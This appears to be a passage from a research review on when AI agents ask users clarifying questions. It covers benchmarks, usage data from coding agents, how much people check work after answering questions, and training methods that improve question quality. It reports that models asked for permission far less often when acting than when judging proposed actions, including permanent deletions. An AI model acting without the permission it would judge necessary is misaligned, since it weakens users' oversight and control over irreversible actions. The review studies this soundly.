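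Instructing a simulator to act more human doesn't reliably make it more realistic either. When Zhou and colleagues added such instructions, based on their own findings, some of the simulator's habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 71 to 65 on a 100-point scale. Real people can also stop answering questions earlier than researchers expect. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, an assistant trained on simulated users also helped real ones, but they answered fewer of its questions than the researchers' model of impatience could explain. The researchers suspect people stop once they feel they have said enough.

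### Do people check less after answering questions?

A benchmark grades the agent's work automatically, but a real user has to read it and decide whether to accept it. Zheng and colleagues tested whether clarifying questions change how carefully people do this. Each of their 180 participants evaluated three responses about everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or arranging a group dinner. Half first answered two either-or questions about their preferences and received responses that followed their choices.

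The researchers prepared the responses in advance and planted an error in two of every three. Each error broke a requirement the participant could see on the screen. For example, the response might recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
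| Time spent on the evaluation page | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Planted errors named | 38% | 30% |

Both groups saw the same proportion of faulty responses, so more accurate answers can't explain the time saved. Some of the saving probably comes from responses that fit participants' preferences better. Participants who had answered questions asked for a change of preference after 11% of responses, compared with 19% in the other group. They had also already thought about some of the options, which may have helped them read the responses faster.

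But the people who answered questions also reported less need to double-check the responses, and they accepted more of the faulty ones. They spent less time reviewing even when the response was correct (53.3 seconds against 75.5), so the time the other group spent on errors doesn't fully explain the difference. The experiment can't show whether they were faster because they checked less or because the responses fit better, since everyone who answered questions also received a tailored response.

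The evidence on error detection is weaker. The fall from 38% to 30% in errors named could be due to chance. The difference is clearer within the group that answered questions, who named 23% of the errors in parts of the decision that a question had covered and 37% of the errors elsewhere. Someone who has just said they want to install the lock themselves may feel that installation is settled and overlook the delivery date.

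If the 8-point drop is real, it could outweigh the time saved. Participants who answered questions spent 46 seconds less on each response, not counting the time it took to answer. If an unnoticed error takes 60 minutes to fix, as in the dinner example, 8 more missed errors per 100 faulty responses add an average of 4.8 minutes to each faulty response. The two effects cancel out when about one response in six is faulty. If fewer are faulty, the questions save time overall, and they may also spare people from revising correct responses.

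The participants did not find the questions burdensome, rating the extra effort at 2.8 out of 7. This is more direct evidence than the ratings in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, because those annotators only read transcripts. But choosing between two options in a study is easier than returning to a half-forgotten task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a small study of people supervising a web agent, six participants wanted more clarifying questions, and two of them wanted the questions grouped into one interruption.

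### Judging when to ask and actually asking

Tests can also mislead about how willing agents are to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) shows that models are more willing to ask when they judge a proposed action than when they carry out the task themselves. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios. In one, the user says, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder," and the proposed action either moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

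Ten models first judged the proposed actions. They then received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to complete with simulated tools, including one for asking the user. Every model asked less often when it had to act than when it judged. The rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

These figures are about permission. Twelve of the 156 scenarios deliberately leave out a fact the agent needs, but none of them is among the 48 used for this comparison. The results therefore don't show that agents also ask fewer clarification questions when they act, although the low rates of asking in ordinary coding products suggest they might.

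The comparison doesn't show what caused the drop either. The models judged actions that were written out for them, with asking for permission as one of the options, but when they acted, they had to think of the action themselves, and the instructions never mentioned permission. Even switching between five equivalent ways of asking the same question changed how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act by up to 52.5 points.

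Three of the models also took a test in which a written policy determined whether to ask, and they chose correctly at least 97% of the time. The models therefore seem to have trouble recognizing the need to ask when no rule states it. The agents' questions often combined several purposes. Pochampally replied to 227 of them with a plain "yes". Of these, 120 were simple requests for permission, and the agent went ahead after 117 of them. The other 107 offered alternatives, asked about timing or also asked for information, and a "yes" left many of them unresolved.

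### What deployed agents do

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how often a deployed agent asks for clarification, based on 500,000 Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. According to the software company Cosmic's discussion of Anthropic's chart, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%.

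Claude Code stopped on its own to clarify vague requests and offer choices, but also to get diagnostic information or test results (21% of these stops) and missing credentials or access (12%). Many stops of the last two kinds were probably unavoidable, because an agent can rarely guess a password or the result of a test on someone else's computer.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude Code give some idea of the questions it failed to ask. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of these users supplied something the agent could have asked for, while others corrected plain mistakes. Another 5% interrupted to change the requirements, and an earlier question couldn't have prevented that if they had only just changed their minds.

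*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, and the two studies may have counted questions differently. A correction also doesn't prove that a question would have helped, because the agent may simply have made a mistake.

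### Why usage data can't show what a question is worth

Measuring what a question gained requires knowing how the same task would have gone without it, but usage data show only what happened. Comparing sessions with and without questions is misleading because agents ask more often when a task is hard, which could make useful questions look harmful. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked in 7.5% of information tasks that failed even when the request was complete, and in 2.9% of the others.

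The outcome of real sessions is also uncertain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic used a model to judge from the transcript whether each session succeeded, and looked for evidence such as passing tests. The transcripts don't show whether anyone used the code afterwards, or whether the agent's failure to ask a question caused problems later.

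The logs contain even less information about costs. If a reply arrives 20 minutes after a question, the user may have spent that time thinking about it or may have been away. The logs also don't record what other work the question interrupted or how long the user took to get back to it. Anthropic also reports that, between August and December 2025, its staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models, more practice and different tasks could all have contributed, so this doesn't show that fewer questions improved the results.

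A company could find out more with an experiment. Whenever the agent was about to ask a low-risk question, the software could randomly either send it or tell the agent to continue with its best guess. The company could then compare the finished work and the total time people spent on it, including later corrections. None of these usage studies ran such an experiment.

### People who run several agents

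Usage data show that some people now divide their attention among many agents. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports OpenAI's figures for one week in June 2026. That week, 64% of individual users never ran more than one agent at a time. Among OpenAI's own workers, only 11% kept to a single agent, and 29% ran five or more at once.

OpenAI reports that by June the top 1% of its internal users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work per day. Sixty hours is an average of 2.5 agents running at once over 24 hours, or 7.5 over an eight-hour working day. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's study doesn't measure whether this improved the quality of the work or reduced the total time it took. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) mentions a growing number of heavy users who feel mentally exhausted from supervising several agents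 at once.

Neither company has published how long agents wait when one person has several to answer, so the queues in Wang and colleagues' model haven't been tested against real use. A rough calculation suggests that one question an hour from each agent could be enough to overload someone. With 7.5 agents, the person would get a question every 8 minutes. A developer who needs 10–15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug would be interrupted again before recovering.

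## How much of the cost disappears when agents ask better questions?

Agents that ask better questions can ease the load on someone who supervises several of them. An agent that has to ask falls behind a fully informed one partly because it may miss gaps or ask things the user can't answer, and training or better design can reduce that loss. But the user also has to stop, read and reply, and the work may have to wait. Some of that effort and delay would remain even if every question were good.

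### Which missing details matter

In *Asking What Matters* (April 2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained a small model to ask about incomplete software problems. They started with 112 reports that experts had rated as badly incomplete, taken from SWE-Bench, the larger set from which SWE-Bench Verified was drawn. Using the experts' notes, they defined six categories of missing information, such as error messages, software versions and the behaviour the user expected.

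GPT-5 then removed one to three of these categories from the reports in SWE-Bench Verified. On 700 of the shortened reports, a coding agent that could not ask questions solved 23.7% of the problems, compared with 43.8% when given the full reports.

To estimate how much each category mattered, the team trained a model to predict success from the categories present, then divided the credit using Shapley values from game theory. This method adds the categories in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the predicted success rate. Suppose that rate is 20% with neither the error message nor the version number, 40% with the message alone, 30% with the version number alone and 44% with both. The message adds 20 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its share is 17 points. The same calculation gives the version number a share of 7 points.

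Error information received 34% of the total weight, followed by details of how to make the change (18%), software versions (16%), steps to reproduce the fault (14%), expected behaviour (11%) and outside references (7%). The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative. The team also argues that the details most often missing are not the ones that matter most, but the paper gives conflicting figures for this. In the text, expected behaviour is missing most often, from 65% of incomplete reports, and error information is missing from 33%. The table has these two figures the other way round. If the table is right, error information is both the most important kind of information and the one most often missing.

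### Which questions a user can answer

A question about an important detail is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as an error log or a version number. Unanswerable ones often asked about the program's inner workings, such as the order in which its components run. A real user may know more or less than the report contains, so this measure only approximates what users could answer.

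The team trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, first on 3,000 examples of suitable questions and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward for a set of questions is

reward = ¼ × (share not already answered + share not generic or repetitive + share answerable + average weight of the categories asked about)

A set of questions that does badly on one term gets no credit for later terms. Every term is a share or an average, so adding a question worse than the others lowers it, even though the reward has no separate penalty for the number of questions.

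The table shows the results on 250 problems. All the questions went to a simulated user in a single message before the coding agent began.

| Who asked | Questions per task | Success | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B, examples only | 1.5 | 24.2% | 9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% | 69% |
| Qwen3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 36.8% | 75% |
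| Nobody (full report given) | 0 | 41.6% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning doubled the number of questions the small model asked and raised its success rate by almost 13 points. The trained model solved about as many problems as GPT-5 (three more) with 41% fewer questions. About 26% of its questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. When a user reported stray spaces in a PDF, the trained model asked for screenshots, an example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit in an intermediate file or came from the typesetting program, which few users would know.

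Even after training, only 37% of the model's questions were answerable, the same share as GPT-5's. The trained model wasted less of the user's time than GPT-5 mainly because it asked fewer questions. It asked about 1.9 unhelpful questions per task, while GPT-5 asked 3.2.

It is less clear which part of the reward produced the improvement. Training without the answerability term gave 24.4% success with 2.5 questions, and training without the category weights gave 32.0% with 2.2. The team concludes that unanswerable questions do active harm by cluttering the information the coding agent sees. But dropping the answerability term lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%, and the model trained on examples alone did no better with a share of 38%. Something these scores don't measure must explain much of the difference.

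### What training saves in minutes

These results can be used to separate the two parts of the penalty. Suppose, as in the dinner example, that a failed task takes 60 minutes to fix and each question takes 3 minutes to answer. Compared with an agent that has the full report, the average losses per task are:

| Way of working | Lost success | Answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 11.5 min | 0 min | 11.5 min |
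| Ask GPT-5's questions | 3.6 min | 15.3 min | 18.9 min |
| Ask the trained model's questions | 2.9 min | 9.0 min | 11.9 min |
| Ask only its answerable questions, with equal success | 2.9 min | 3.4 min | 6.2 min |

Replacing GPT-5's questions with the trained model's cuts the time lost from 19 minutes to 12, a 37% reduction. Nearly all of the saving is in the user's time. Under these assumptions, however, asking the trained model's questions still loses as much time as guessing. If a failure took two hours to fix, guessing would lose 23 minutes, GPT-5's questions about the same, and the trained model's 15.

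The last row is hypothetical, but it suggests that better questions could remove about two-thirds of GPT-5's penalty. They would do little to reduce waiting, because both models already send all their questions in one message. If the agent sits idle for 20 minutes until the reply comes, both totals rise by 20 minutes, and the trained model removes only 18% of the penalty.

### Rewarding each useful question

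Trinh and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3 32B, on HiL-Bench. Ask-F1 is a poor training signal by itself because the agent receives it only once, at the end of a task. The team therefore split it into smaller rewards. The agent earns 0.3 for a question that addresses a blocker and loses 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or asks again about a resolved blocker. At the end, it also earns a reward equal to the share of blockers it has found.

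This reward favours asking. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so the agent gains on average from any question with more than about a 15% chance of success. An agent whose questions each had only that chance would need six or seven to find each blocker, which would take the user about 20 minutes at 3 minutes per question. That is reasonable if one blocker ruins an hour's work, but far too many questions for a developer in the middle of fixing a bug.

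The team trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of tasks passed all rose on the kind of work used in training, and rose by less on the other kind. The paper's text doesn't state the size of these gains or the number of questions before and after training, so the saving in the user's time is unknown.

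Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognize uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer between the two kinds of work supports this, and the rise in precision means that the model didn't simply ask more questions. But both kinds of work used the same question tool, which rejects broad questions and answers one blocker at a time, so part of what carried over may be skill at using that tool. Every test task also contained blockers, so the experiment doesn't show whether training made the model ask needlessly when nothing was missing.

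### Comparing asking with carrying on

A good result after a question doesn't prove that the question helped, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, a different team from the one behind AM-BENCH, dealt with this by running the same task both ways. At a chosen point in a task, they copied the situation and ran it several times. In some copies the agent first asked a particular question, and in the others it carried on as it saw fit. The question's value is

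value = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

A small add-on model, the controller, learns to predict this value. The agent, Qwen3 4B, learns from the same runs how to choose questions and use the answers. In the finished system, the controller considers up to six possible questions and asks the best one if its predicted value is above zero.

The team keeps updating the controller because the value of a question changes as the agent improves. Asking helps more as the agent gets better at using answers, and less as it gets better at working alone. For instance, a user asked for a script to average the data in a file but didn't say which column to use. The untrained agent assumed the first column, while the trained agent wrote a script that let the user name the column, which reduced the need to ask. Design choices like this can save the user time and prevent mistakes.

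The table compares the untrained model, the same model trained only on the results of its tasks, and CLEAT, on six of the ten tests:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on results only | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 42.3 | 63.7 |
| Airline customer service | 23.8 | 24.3 | 35.0 |
| Retail customer service | 20.9 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Telecoms customer service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Judging whether to ask (IN3) | 65.7 | 66.1 | 84.0 |
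| Questions with missing details (AskMind) | 38.7 | 39.7 | 48.4 |

Much of the improvement is in the trained agent itself, which still scored 59.5 on travel planning without the controller. But the model is small and all the users were simulated, so the gains may not carry over to today's leading models or to real people.

Huang and colleagues don't report how many questions the agent asked before or after training, or how often it asked when nothing was missing. On IN3, which mixes vague and complete instructions, the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and was right about whether to ask on 84.0% of all instructions. It must therefore have been right less often on the complete instructions than on the vague ones, and asked needlessly on at least 16% of them. If only one instruction in ten was complete, that rate would be about 30%.

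The training gave the agent little reason to limit its questions. Unless a test sets a penalty for asking, the controller asks whenever it expects any gain. The method could easily include a penalty, since the team's formula for a task's result already has a term that penalizes each question.

### Checking a question against earlier answers

An agent can also improve its questions without training. *Ask Less, Ask Better* tests memory-guided review, in which the agent drafts a question and the same model reviews it in a separate step. The reviewer sees everything the user has said, word for word, a summary of the task, and links to the evidence. It can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it because the answer is already known or the agent can look it up. The review adds about 1.8 model calls and 15,000 tokens per task.

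The table gives averages over limits of one, two and three questions, for eight models on customer-service tasks. The last column compares each method with an agent that has no reviewer but the same attention cost.

| Method | Attention cost | Change in reward at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit only | 2.06 | – |
| Limit and review without memory | 1.92 | −0.7 |
| Limit, review and task summary | 1.85 | +0.1 |
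| Limit and memory-guided review | 1.80 | +0.2 |

Memory-guided review lowered the attention cost by about 13% and the number of questions by 11%, from about 1.4 per task to 1.2. The reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9. The review removed 20% of the questions that the judge rated least valuable but only 5% of the most valuable ones. Without memory, the reviewer had no access to answers that had dropped out of the recent conversation, and it removed good and bad questions alike.

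The questions therefore improved, but the trade-off hardly changed. At equal cost, the gain of 0.2 points is too small to distinguish from zero, so a slightly tighter limit would have done about as well. In the dinner example's terms, the review saves the user about half a minute per task, but extra failures add about as much back.

In the shopping tasks, the reviewer also tended to wrongly treat the shopper's preference as known because the product page listed certain sizes or colours. Requiring it to give a specific reason for each question it blocked raised the reward by 5.2 points on three models, but did not help in retail customer service.

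### Asking when the answer is worth more than it costs

None of these methods weighs each question against what it costs the user. The value-of-information rule of Dong and colleagues does: the agent asks its best question only if the answer is worth more than the price, and decides again after each reply. A question's worth is the difference between the best result the agent can expect with the answer and without it:

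value of a question = Σ (chance of each answer × best expected result after that answer) − best expected result now

Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the group would prefer the first of two restaurants, and choosing the right one saves 60 minutes. A question about the budget has a 75% chance of making it 90% sure of the first restaurant and a 25% chance of making it 90% sure of the second. Either way, its choice will be right 90% of the time instead of 70%, so the question is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. A question about the neighbourhood might have an equal chance of making it 90% sure of the first restaurant or only 50% sure. The agent would learn something, but the first restaurant would still be at least as good a choice as the second, so the question is worth nothing.

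In a test that mixed guessing games with medical diagnosis, the rule scored 14.14 after subtracting a penalty for the questions it asked. The best alternative, which asked until the model's confidence passed a hand-tuned threshold, scored 11.49.

Because the rule looks only one question ahead, it could fail on tasks like those in HiL-Bench. Suppose a task has four blockers, the agent has a 10% chance of guessing each one, and a failure takes an hour to fix. The first answer raises the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, which saves about three seconds on average. The agent would never ask, although all four answers would save almost an hour and take the user only 12 minutes.

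### Why the adapted rule did worse

The version of this rule in *Ask Less, Ask Better* did much less well. The table shows average results for three GPT models on the customer-service tasks:

| Method | Questions per task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.12 | 58.9 |
| Adapted rule, as first run | 3.40 | 57.3 |
| Adapted rule, stricter threshold and strictly enforced | 1.73 | 51.0 |
| Limit of two | 1.63 | 54.5 |
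| Limit of two and adapted rule | 1.61 | 50.3 |
| Limit of two and memory-guided review | 1.47 | 51.5 |

The first version didn't reduce the number of questions, partly because it was lenient. In 82% of reviews, the best question's estimated value was above the threshold, and in most tasks the agent could send a question anyway after the rule rejected it several times. Enforcing the rule strictly did reduce the number of questions, but the reward was still 4.2 points lower than with a plain limit at the same attention cost, so leniency can't be the whole explanation.

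A more important difference is that the adaptation measures how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user, not how much it would improve the result. If the only two flights available are with the same airline, learning the user's favourite airline reduces that uncertainty but can't improve the choice. The CLEAT study tested this distinction during training. When Huang and colleagues chose practice questions by how much they revealed instead of by their effect on the result, average scores fell on all six tests, and the airline score dropped from 35.0 to 23.3.

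Huang and colleagues also built their own adaptation, in which the untrained model predicts its chance of success with and without asking. It beat the plain model on eight of ten tests, but the team had to tune a threshold for each group of tests, which the original rule does not require. On one guessing game, the adaptation lowered the score from 49 to 39.

Both adaptations rely on probabilities that the model generates, which may be unreliable on long tasks. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Probabilities were easier to estimate in Dong and colleagues' tests, because each question had a fixed set of answers and some tests also supplied the list of possibilities.

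The rule may also be less useful to a model that already asks well. Dong and colleagues tested two models that are much older than the best ones in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. In that study, agents with a question limit and the adapted rule earned less than agents with the same limit and memory-guided review. At equal attention cost, the difference was 2.2 points for GPT-4.1, 3.2 for GPT-5.4 and 6.1 for GPT-6 Astra, the model whose own questions were the most efficient.
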